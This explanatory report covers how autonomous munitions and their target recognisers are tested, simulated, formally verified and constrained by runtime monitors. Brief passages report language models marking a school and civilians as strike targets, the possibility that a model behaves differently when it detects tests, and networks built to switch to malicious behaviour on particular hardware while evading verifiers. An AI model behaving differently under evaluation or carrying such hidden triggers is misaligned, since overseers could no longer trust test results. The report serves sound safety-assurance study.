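Testers can try a new tactic before an enemy does, either by having a friendly crew switch radars on and off in front of the munition or by writing the tactic into a computer simulation and running it thousands of times. Tests aimed at suspected weaknesses usually find faults much faster than flights that imitate ordinary use, but they do not give a failure rate.

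If testers draw situations at random from the operational profile Q, the share of tests that fail estimates the probability of failure on demand. If they pick situations because they expect trouble, each failure reveals a situation that adds to this probability, but not by how much. Suppose 40 of 1,000 hand-picked situations make the munition fail. The failure rate in use could be far below 4% if all 40 depend on rare coincidences, or higher than 4% if the testers overlooked a common situation that also causes failure.

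A deliberate search that finds no failures is just as hard to turn into a failure probability. The 3/n bound assumes tests drawn from Q, so 1,000 hand-picked tests without a failure do not support an upper limit of 0.3%.

### Covering combinations

Combinatorial testing is a systematic way to search for failures. If ten factors might affect the munition, such as wind, time of day, the number of transmitters and the delay before a second transmitter starts, and testers choose four values for each, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. Flying all of them at ten a day would take 287 years.

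Testing every pair of values is much easier. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 in all. Each flight sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 of these combinations. Colbourn (2013) gives an array of 26 tests that covers every pair of values for fifteen factors with four values each. Deleting any five factors leaves a plan for ten, so the testers could finish in three days.

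*Combinatorial testing*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, explains why this should work. In the software NIST's researchers studied, one or two factors triggered most failures, and nobody has yet found a failure that needed more than six. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* reports that in one web server, about 40% of the failures each depended on a single value, another 30% on two values together, and almost 90% on three or fewer.

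Testing pairs is therefore a start, but NIST warns that it is not enough. The munition's labelling fault needs three conditions: one radar stops, another starts within two seconds, and the two lie on nearly the same bearing. The 26 flights can cover at most 41% of the possible triples. The table shows how the minimum number of flights grows for ten factors with four values each, though real plans need more than the minimum.

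| Factors combined | Combinations to cover | Fewest flights that could cover them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 |

NIST argues that if no failure involves more than t factors, testing every combination of t values is in some sense equivalent to testing everything. But the evidence that t is at most six comes from failures that people found and explained. A failure that involved eight factors would be rare, so it would probably be missing from the records.

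The testers also have to choose the right factors and values. If they try delays of 5, 30, 120 and 600 seconds, no arrangement of the flights will trigger a fault that needs a delay under two seconds. With a learned recogniser, they can list fog, season and type of vehicle, but the model may be reacting to a background feature that nobody thought to list.

Coverage can still help check tests flown for other reasons. *Measuring and Specifying Combinatorial Coverage of Test Input Configurations* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei) describes how to calculate which combinations an existing set of tests includes. An army could apply this to its 300 clean flights and discover, for example, that none combined rain, a town and a second transmitter. *Challenges of Assured Autonomy* (Kuhn, 2024) includes such measures among the promising new approaches to autonomous systems.

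None of this gives a failure rate. A covering plan uses each value about equally often, so a quarter of the flights might be in fog even if only one real flight in fifty is. One failure in 26 such flights therefore does not mean the munition would fail on 4% of real flights.

### Letting a computer look for failures

A program can choose each new test using the results of earlier ones. Engineers describe a scenario with a set of numbers, such as the positions of the transmitters and when they switch on. They also define a score for how close a run came to failure, such as the distance between the munition's aim point and the nearest civilian object. The program runs some random scenarios, keeps those with the worst scores, changes their numbers slightly and runs them again. If the score worsens gradually as scenarios get closer to a failure, the program will usually find it in far fewer runs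 than random testing.

With the labelling fault, the score worsens abruptly. A delay of 2.1 seconds looks as safe as a delay of a minute, but just below two seconds the munition selects the port. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce road testing for cars with automated functions. It points out that scenario testing relies on smooth behaviour between neighbouring test points, which does not hold in general.

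Engineers who can see inside the munition's software can do better by searching for errors, such as a military label on a civilian transmitter, instead of failures. These errors happen more often than wrong attacks, so a search should find one sooner.

The failing scenarios that a search finds need sorting by hand, because five hundred of them may be slight variations on one fault, and some may be impossible outside the simulator, such as one in which a ship moves five kilometres between two radar readings.

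Researchers can sometimes estimate a failure rate from near misses in ordinary use. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies that recorded how close cars came to colliding in normal driving, fitted a statistical distribution to the most extreme cases and extended it to estimate how often cars would collide. The estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than counting crashes, but they depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. The method would be no use for the labelling fault, which produces no near misses.

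### Making rare failures common

Simulation can estimate a failure rate directly if the runs are drawn from Q. With n runs and a failure probability of p, testers expect np failures, and the standard error of their estimate is about 1/√(np) of the true value. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value takes about 100 failures. If the munition fails once in a million flights, testers need about 100 million runs, which would take more than three years at one run a second.

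Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by drawing situations from a distribution G, in which failures are more common than in the original distribution Q. Each failure in a situation x gets a weight of Q(x)/G(x), which corrects for the difference in how often the two distributions produce x. The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

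Suppose the munition fails only if two independent coincidences occur on the same flight, each with a probability of one in 1,000. The failure probability is then one in a million. Testers set the simulator so that each coincidence occurs on half the runs and both occur together on a quarter. Each failure then has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004. In 300 runs they expect 75 failures, which gives an estimate of 75 × 0.000004/300, or one in a million, the correct value. The standard error is 10% of that value. Simulating at the original probabilities would take about 100 million runs to reach the same standard error.

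The method works well in this example because the testers knew which coincidences to make common. Suppose the munition also has a fault they don't know about, which causes a failure on one in 1,000 flights when neither coincidence occurs. Only a quarter of the 300 simulated runs have neither coincidence, so there is a 93% chance that no run reveals the fault. In that case, the testers would report a failure rate of about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%, when the true rate is about one in 1,000.

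The remedy is to run many ordinary simulations as well. Three million runs without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, that any such overlooked fault causes failure in at most one run in a million. On 200 processors, each completing one run a second, that takes about four hours. This is little effort compared with live flights, but it gives up much of the computing time that the deliberate search saves.

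Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured the gain for driverless cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, then weighted the results to reflect how often such manoeuvres occur in normal traffic. They tested a real car on test tracks, surrounded by this virtual traffic, and the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than it would have been in normal traffic. That gain applies to crashes caused by other vehicles' movements. The method would probably not have exposed the trouble Waymo's cars had with closed freeway lanes, unless someone had thought to put closed lanes in the simulation.

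Importance sampling is harder to apply on the road than in simulation. Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that used it to justify less road testing. Routes have many characteristics, and testers would have to know how common each combination of them is to calculate the weights. Engineers may also choose routes where failures clustered by chance, and then correct for a pattern that has no underlying cause.

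### Splitting the risk in two

Another method in the review avoids some of these problems. Many failures need a trigger, so their rate is how often the trigger occurs multiplied by the chance that the system then fails. Testers can measure these two factors separately, using the cheapest suitable method for each.

For the munition, the army could monitor radio signals around ports without flying anything. Suppose this shows, with 97.5% confidence, that the two-transmitter coincidence would arise on at most one flight in 400. The developers repair the labelling fault, and testers then stage the coincidence 185 times without a wrong attack. These tests show, again with 97.5% confidence, that the munition would fail in at most 2% of such coincidences. Multiplying the two limits gives a limit of one wrong attack in 20,000 flights. The chance that either limit is wrong is at most 5%, so the army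 can have 95% confidence in the result. Showing the same with ordinary test flights would take 60,000 flights without a wrong attack.

The limit covers only wrong attacks that begin with this coincidence. To cover all wrong attacks, the testers would need a complete list of triggers, which they do not have. A similar method for driverless cars, which Betschinske and colleagues also describe, multiplies how often each type of scenario occurs by the simulated chance of failure in it. Its developers concluded that identifying all the relevant types needed more research.

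Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten approaches and found that all had substantial shortcomings and that no alternative could fully replace driving on real roads. They expect scenario testing to play a large part in future safety checks, but road data will still be needed to find out which scenarios occur.

### When the simulator is wrong

The results so far describe only the simulated munition. The real munition can fail in situations where the simulated one also fails, or where the simulated one succeeds. The real failure probability is therefore at most the simulated failure probability plus d, the probability that the munition fails in reality but succeeds in simulation.

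Suppose 100 million simulated runs give a failure rate of one in a million. Testers then make 300 live flights, recreate each in the simulator, and find no case in which the real munition failed and the simulated one succeeded. The 95% upper bound on d, the probability of such a case, is 1%, so the bound on the real failure rate is 1.0001%. The 300 flights alone would have given a bound of 1%.

To get more than this, the testers have to argue that the simulator is accurate in situations where they have not checked it. Comparing hits and misses is a poor basis for that argument because each flight gives only one result. But each flight also produces thousands of measurements, such as the error in each bearing and the range at which the munition first detects a transmitter. If the simulated bearings are accurate to half a degree and the real ones only to two degrees, the simulator is wrong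 even if the munition hits the right target in both flights.

Engineers usually adjust a simulator until it matches the flights they already have, so they should test it against flights they held back, or record its predictions before new flights. These test flights should include difficult places, since a simulator that reproduces desert flights well may lack the reflections and crowded radio traffic of a town.

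Betschinske and colleagues consider current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles too inaccurate to replace road tests of cars completely. Small inaccuracies can grow as they pass through the system. Developers can avoid some of these inaccuracies by replaying recorded sensor data through new software, which is common practice in the car industry. But the recordings may no longer be valid if the developers change a sensor or even move it, and they become outdated as traffic changes. A recording also can't adapt to what the new software does. If a munition's new software would have turned left where the old version turned right, the recording doesn't contain what the sensors would have picked up after the left turn.

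A simulator also tends to reflect its builders' assumptions, such as the Patriot designers' expectation that a battery would run for only a few hours in one place.

Simulation is easier to justify when testers use it to decide which live tests to fly. If it predicts failures near ports at dusk, they can test those conditions first. If the prediction is wrong, they waste some flights, but any failure they observe is real.

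### Testing a target recogniser

Simulating a camera is especially difficult because a learned recogniser may respond to details of a picture that people do not notice. Testers usually measure the recogniser on ordinary pictures first, then photograph the same vehicles in rain, fog and low sun, among rubble or parked cars, under netting, and disguised as something else. They count missed targets separately from civilian objects marked as targets.

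Small changes in a system's inputs can greatly reduce its accuracy. In December 2021, Defense One reported on an experimental American program for recognising missiles. The program did well on images from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, but it was right only about 25% of the time on images from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. According to the Air Force general who described the test, the program still reported 90% confidence, so an operator relying on that figure would have had no warning of the errors.

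Testers can combine results for different kinds of weather into an overall failure rate if they know how often each kind occurs. They cannot do this with disguise, because the enemy decides how often to use it and will use whatever works. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers spent six days training a detector on Marines walking about. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The trial shows that training on people who walk normally left the detector open to very simple tricks, but it gives no useful failure rate.

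Even a low rate of false alarms can produce mostly wrong selections if targets are scarce. Suppose a drone passes 1,000 civilian vehicles for every military one, and its recogniser marks 1% of the civilian vehicles and 90% of the military ones as targets. It will mark ten civilian vehicles for every 0.9 military ones, so about eleven in twelve of its selections will be wrong. A test with equal numbers of each would hide this problem, because only about 1% of the recogniser's selections would be wrong.

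Armed forces seldom publish error rates for their target-recognition systems. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes learned models that help Ukrainian forces recognise and track targets. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists Russia's Lancet among the loitering munitions that reportedly select targets with AI, and warns that civilian research may end up in weapons without rigorous validation. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine that can complete an attack once a person has picked the target. It says such weapons are still less accurate than skilled humans, but gives no figure.

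### Language models and a school in Minab

More detailed results are available for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three tests published in November by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. In the first, models marked targets in pictures of a computer-generated battlefield with soldiers, civilians, medics and press, seen from almost 200 camera positions. In the second, they reported whether people were visible in drone images, then saw the results of strikes that followed their reports. The third used real satellite pictures of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. An American strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

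The satellite test has the clearest error rate. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* explains that Vals counted an error if a model's box covered the school building or its marked point fell inside the outline. The pictures, from 2024 and 2025, showed the wall separating the school from the military complex. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, or 69%, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. OpenAI's three models never marked it when Vals presented the pictures as real.

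With 22 errors in 32 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 50% to 84%. If each OpenAI model also had 32 trials, as its other percentages suggest, the upper bound for a model with no errors is about 9%. These figures apply to questions about one school, so they do not measure how often either company's models would mark schools in general, and more trials with the same pictures would not change that.

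On the drone pictures, Vals found that models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. The percentages in press reports are easy to misread as error rates. The 71% that NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* gives for Opus 5.5 is the share of responses in which the model marked any target, including correct ones. Vals did not set out to measure targeting accuracy or performance in a working weapon.

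General chat models do not guide loitering munitions today. They respond too slowly and need more computing power than a drone can usually carry, as Vals acknowledged in remarks summarised by UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*. Running the model in a distant data centre would make the weapon depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Anthropic says that today's leading models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Language models can still affect targeting in other ways. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that they helped to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. Vals was more immediately concerned that developers would use them to label large amounts of combat video as training data. A small recogniser trained on those labels could learn the language model's mistakes, and every drone that carried the recogniser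 would have them.

The Minab test also shows how much framing can change a test's result. When Vals described the task as a video game, OpenAI's three models marked the school in 28%, 41% and 34% of trials, up from zero. The change was negligible for Opus 5.5, from 22 trials to 23. A tester who used only the game version would have badly overestimated the OpenAI models' errors on pictures presented as real. Another model could make more errors on pictures presented as real than in the game version.

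Every estimate from testing assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in the tests. If a model behaves differently in tests because of cues such as the style of the images or the wording of its instructions, more tests only measure its test behaviour more precisely. Volkswagen deliberately fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. A target recogniser tuned on simulated images could respond differently to real ones without anyone intending it. Testers can look for this by showing it the same scenes in both forms, or by mixing recorded test cases into its ordinary input. A difference in the results would show that the simulated failure rate does not apply in the field. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the model may be reacting to a cue that the testers left in both sets.

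## Mathematical proof of software and neural networks

A test shows what a program does with one input, while a mathematical proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to try, provided its assumptions hold. The proof also does not depend on how closely test conditions resemble real use.

The munition's position check, for example, should block any attack outside the area the commander has set. If the check receives the target's coordinates as two 32-bit numbers, there are about 18 billion billion possible pairs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need 585 years to test them all. To prove the check correct, engineers write a formula stating that whenever the check allows an attack, the target lies within the area's western, eastern, southern and northern limits. They then show that the formula follows from the code for any coordinates.

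Suppose the programmer wrote the rule as "block the attack if the target is west of the western limit or east of the eastern limit", and likewise for north and south. The proof fails because the target's position could be "not a number", a special value that computers use for the result of an impossible calculation, such as zero divided by zero. Every comparison with this value comes out false, so the target counts as neither west nor east of any limit, and the check allows the attack. Millions of tests with ordinary coordinates would miss this fault. If the programmer changes the rule to "allow the attack only if the target is inside all four limits", the proof succeeds.

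The Department of Defense guidebook describes two main ways to verify a system mathematically. In model checking, engineers build a finite model of the system and a tool automatically checks whether the model has the desired property. In theorem proving, people use interactive software to construct a proof that the design meets its specification.

### A proved kernel on an unmanned helicopter

Few programs have had as much proved about them as seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use the processor and memory. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by researchers who developed seL4, describes a machine-checked proof that everything seL4's 10,000 lines of C code can do matches an abstract specification.

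Further theorems cover the programs that run on top of the kernel. Each program holds permissions, such as the right to send messages to one other program. The integrity theorem states that a program cannot change any data its permissions do not cover, whatever it does. If a camera program's only permission is to send messages to a navigation program, it can alter the navigation program's message buffer and running state but nothing else outside itself.

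For one processor design, the proofs extend to the binary code, so they do not depend on the compiler. They still assume that the hardware behaves as expected and that engineers have configured the system properly. They also do not rule out information leaking through the timing of operations.

DARPA used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. In 2013, professional attackers hired by the agency broke into the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they chose. Boeing engineers then rebuilt the software of the mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and directs the flight-control computer. Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that seL4 divided this computer into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, and the other ran the camera software on Linux, an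 ordinary operating system.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attackers had all the code and documentation, and the engineers had given them full control of the camera's partition. The attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft. According to DARPA (2025), its team was confident enough in the software to run the attack with two test pilots on board.

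Much of the helicopter's software had no proof of correctness. Engineers wrote the mission manager and the cryptographic code in a language that prevents certain crashes and memory errors but does not ensure that a program behaves correctly. The network software was ordinary C code. The argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft was informal. For a quadcopter with the same basic architecture, the designers also assumed that the cryptography was sound and did not consider radio jamming.

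On the munition, this design would stop a faulty target recogniser from overwriting the geographic limits, but the recogniser could still send a wrong label through the channel meant for labels. Similarly, an attacker in the helicopter's camera partition could send false data to the mission manager, which had to check what it received.

The kernel's developers say that engineers can build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing, but the Department of Defense guidebook warns of a high initial investment and difficulties with very large systems. The helicopter project kept its costs down by reusing a kernel that already had a proof and leaving most other code unproved.

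### Proving a property of a neural network

For neural networks, researchers most often try to prove robustness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define it for a network that scores each class and chooses the one with the highest score. For a picture x and a distance ε, the network is robust if it puts every picture within ε of x in the same class as x. Under the most common measure of distance, a picture is within ε of x if no pixel differs by more than ε.

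A toy network can show how such a proof works. Its input is a two-pixel picture, with brightness values p and q between 0 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, p − q) and the other max(0, q − p), so their sum is the contrast between the pixels. The network subtracts both outputs from 0.3 and labels the picture "civilian" if the result is positive and "military" otherwise.

Let both pixels in x be 0.5, and let ε be 0.1. Each pixel can then range from 0.4 to 0.6, so p − q is between −0.2 and 0.2, and each neuron's output is between 0 and 0.2. The lowest possible result appears to be 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, so these interval bounds do not rule out the label "military".

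That result is impossible, because p would have to be brighter than q and q brighter than p. The interval calculation treats the two neurons as unrelated. A verifier, a program that tries to prove such properties, can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases.

| Quantity | No split | If p is at least q | If q is at least p |
|---|---|---|---|
| p − q | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0 |
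| First neuron | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 |
| Second neuron | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Result | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

The result is at least 0.1 in both cases, so every picture within the distance receives the label "civilian". If ε were 0.2, the property would be false, because pixels of 0.7 and 0.3 would give −0.1. Anyone could confirm this counterexample by running the network on it.

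Splitting soon requires a lot of computation, because 30 neurons that could each be active or inactive give up to about a billion cases. Modern verifiers reduce this number by calculating bounds that express how neurons depend on the input. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, z) is never above the straight line z/2 + 0.1. The first neuron is therefore at most (p − q)/2 + 0.1, and the second at most (q − p)/2 + 0.1. When the verifier adds these bounds, p and q cancel out and leave 0.2. This proves that the result is at least 0.1 without splitting.

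In a large network, these bounds are often too loose to settle the question alone, so the verifier splits the problem into parts, calculates new bounds for each, and splits again wherever the bounds are still too loose. Verifiers run this method, called branch and bound, on graphics processors, which can work on many parts at once.

### From five inputs to 138 million parameters

In an early success, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that prototype neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, obeyed certain rules. One rule was that a network should not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also found a case in which a network broke a different rule.

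Researchers still compare verifiers on the ACAS Xu networks, which each have about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs, but they also use much larger networks. The largest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) has 138 million parameters. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The competing teams chose the problems by vote, so a verifier might do much worse on a weapon's recogniser.

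The competition report also gives results for networks trained specifically to be robust and tested on small colour photographs in ten categories. One network, trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel, labelled 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.0% kept their correct label under any such change. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, or about 3%, labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier proved robustness for 35.5%.

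A recogniser that is wrong on more than 40% of pictures would be useless in a munition. One with fewer categories might do better, but these figures suggest that developers would have to give up a lot of accuracy to prove robustness to even small changes.

### Why nobody can write "civilian" in pixels

The ACAS Xu rules are easy to state because the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. An army wants a target recogniser to reject every input showing a civilian, but nobody can write "showing a civilian" as a condition on pixels, which is why the recogniser has to learn from labelled pictures.

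Engineers therefore prove a substitute property, such as robustness to small changes in each picture in a test set. But if a person turns sideways or a cloud passes over the sun, many pixels change by more than 3%, and the proof no longer applies. One set of competition problems covers camera movement, which is closer to the conditions a munition would encounter, but the movements are only about 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees.

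A recogniser can also be robust but wrong. If it mistakes a civilian antenna on a trailer for a military one, a verifier may prove that it makes the same error on every nearby picture.

Researchers have tried to state properties in physical terms by adding a second network, a generator, that produces the pictures. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator produces a picture from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so engineers can state a property for a whole range of positions and headings.

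The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not cover a wet taxiway at dusk if the generator cannot produce one. A generator for the munition would have to produce images of civilians in every posture and kind of clothing, behind every sort of obstacle and in any light. Engineers could check this only by comparing samples of its images with real ones, so they would again be relying on sampling, which the proof was meant to avoid.

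### Wrong proofs and wrong models

The first of Littlewood and Strigini's two objections to relying on proofs is that a proof may contain a mistake, whether a person or a program produced it. Even someone who found the mistake would not know how often the software failed, since the rate could be anything from very low to very high. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce this problem.

For ordinary code, machine checking has largely removed the risk of relying on a flawed proof. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it, so it does not matter who wrote the proof. The checker itself could still have a fault, but this is much less likely than a mistake in a long proof written by hand.

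Neural-network verifiers are less trustworthy because most give an answer without a proof that a separate program can check. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. There were 1,135 such answers in total, of which 955 came from an unfinished tool with a late bug and only one came from the winner. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require a checkable proof whenever a verifier reports that a property holds.

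Rounding can also make a verifier give a wrong result. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a two-neuron network that gives positive inputs one label and negative inputs another. Its weights were so small that an earlier program, which had not been proved correct, rounded a key quantity to zero. A value of zero would mean that no change in the input could change the label. A certifier with a machine-checked proof gave a tiny positive value instead.

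AI systems have become far better at writing proofs since 2025, which makes it realistic to prove code that engineers would once only have tested, such as the helicopter's network software. AI systems can also write verifiers. Two researchers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to create the verifier Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems in the main track with no recorded wrong answers.

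Littlewood and Strigini's second objection, which they considered more fundamental, is that a proof applies only to formal descriptions of the product and its surroundings, and either description may be wrong. For example, a proof that assumed exact arithmetic would not have revealed the fault in the Patriot's clock.

The same gap exists for neural networks. Computers round after each step, so the order of a sum can change its result. With standard 64-bit numbers, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can give 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behaved well in the exact model but switched to malicious behaviour on particular hardware or software. None of the verifiers they tested detected this. Kaulen and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in networks that had not been sabotaged, where some counterexamples worked on one machine but not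 on another.

Engineers can account for rounding in the proof if they know exactly how the deployed computer does its arithmetic. A wrong specification is harder to deal with. If the munition's designers had specified the two-second delay themselves, an AI system could quickly prove that the code follows that wrong specification.

AI could help here if the designers asked it to prove a broader property, for example that no label ever stays attached to a different transmitter. The proof would fail and expose the two-second case. But someone has to think of the property first, and a person still has to judge whether it describes what the army wants. Checking a specification this way is easier than reading all the code, because the specification can be much shorter.

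### How a proof limits risk

*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) shows how to express the value of a proof as a probability. Let P be the probability that a program has no faults, and f the probability that a program with faults fails on any given use. The probability that the program gets through T uses without failing is P + (1 − P)(1 − f)^T. This never falls below P, however large T is.

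Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the proved position check has no faults. The chance that it will ever allow an attack outside the limits is then at most 1%, even if the army launches 100,000 drones. Three million tests without a failure would support a bound of one failure in a million flights, but at that rate the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 flights would still be almost 10%.

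The 99% has to allow for wrong assumptions as well as mistakes in the proof, and it is difficult to justify. Bertolino and Strigini suggest basing such figures on how often similar proofs have missed defects, but when they wrote, nobody was collecting the necessary statistics. They also recommend testing software that has a proof, because if the software contains a fault, it might fail every time. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission, and one realistic test could have revealed it.

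### Which weapon functions suit proof

Bertolino and Strigini consider it plausible to claim that a program is perfect if it does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, and engineers have checked it thoroughly. Several of a weapon's safety functions are nearly this simple.

| Function | What engineers could prove | What they would have to assume |
|---|---|---|
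| Arming | The warhead arms only after launch, a minimum distance and a valid command | The sensors report launch and distance correctly |
| Geographic limits | The software never orders an attack outside the set area | The position is accurate and the operator marked the right area |
| Time limit | The software never starts an attack after the set time | The clock is right |
| Abort command | A valid command cancels the attack within a fixed time | The command arrives early enough |

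An enemy can make these assumptions false. Spoofed satellite signals could make a target outside the area appear to be inside it, and jamming could block an abort command. Engineers can test the receiver and the radio separately, using the proof to identify the conditions those tests have to cover.

The program that records transmitters and their labels is more complicated, but engineers could still prove that it reassesses a label whenever the position changes. This would catch the labelling fault if it came from a coding error. Proof may also suit a small network that steers the munition using a few measured quantities, as in ACAS Xu.

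Proof does not suit judgements about what a target is, such as whether a soldier is surrendering or a building has civilians inside, so engineers have to rely on sample cases. They can surround the recogniser with proved checks, but these block only mistakes that break a rule the engineers can write down.

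## Limits and monitors that act while the weapon operates

An army can reduce the harm from an undetected fault by restricting what the faulty software can do. If something reliably stops a munition from attacking outside a box around an enemy air base, no fault in its target recogniser can make it attack a town 20 kilometres away. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as separating safety enforcement from the controller's other functions.

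On the munition, a complex main controller would handle flight and select targets. A much simpler monitor would check each proposed action against a few rules. If the action broke a rule, a switch would hand control to a fallback, such as an autopilot that returns the munition to its holding circle.

The fallback controller has to work from whatever state the munition is in when it takes over. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that designers therefore define a recovery region, the set of states from which this simple controller can always keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed yet but cannot brake in time. To be useful, a monitor has to intervene before the system leaves the recovery region.

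The monitor does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers do not have to verify the monitor again each time they retrain the target recogniser. This makes updates easier to accept, but only for the failures that the monitor can stop. Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers using runtime assurance still need some confidence in the main controller. The Department of Defense guidebook adds that the monitor needs its own verification, and that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

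### One engagement under a monitor

Suppose a commander limits the munition to a geographic box, 40 minutes and one attack. It is circling at 1,500 metres when the labelling fault marks the harbour radar as military, and the main controller begins a dive towards the port.

Ten times a second, the monitor uses the munition's position and direction of flight to calculate where it would hit the ground. The port is 400 metres outside the box. As soon as the predicted impact point crosses the boundary, the switch disconnects the main controller and makes the warhead safe. The fallback autopilot then pulls the munition up and flies it back to the holding circle. The munition transmits a record of the event, so engineers learn about the fault without anyone being hurt.

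If the munition dives at 100 metres a second and needs 300 metres of height to pull out, the monitor can stop the attack only in the first 12 seconds. If the munition swerves out of the box in the last three seconds, the monitor can only make the warhead safe, and the falling munition may still kill someone. The designers therefore need a margin inside the box's boundary wide enough to cover any swerve possible in those three seconds.

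The monitor calculates the impact point itself because the main controller could report one set of coordinates and steer towards another. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a similar problem on an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005, with plenty of fuel in its other tanks. The fuel-control computer gave correct commands, but they never reached the pumps. A separate unit detected the low fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer disregarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that monitors should check properties that matter to the safety of the whole system, such as fuel distribution, instead of whether each component follows its specification.

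### The record on fighter aircraft

The best-known success of runtime assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

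Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

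Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch repeated those figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The F-35 received the technology in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that two types of Navy jet will be next.

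The lives saved are strong evidence that the system works, but they do not show how often it fails. Even if the system had never failed when needed, 12 successes would give a 95% upper bound of 22% on its probability of failure on demand. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, and a figure that precise needs support from simulation or analysis.

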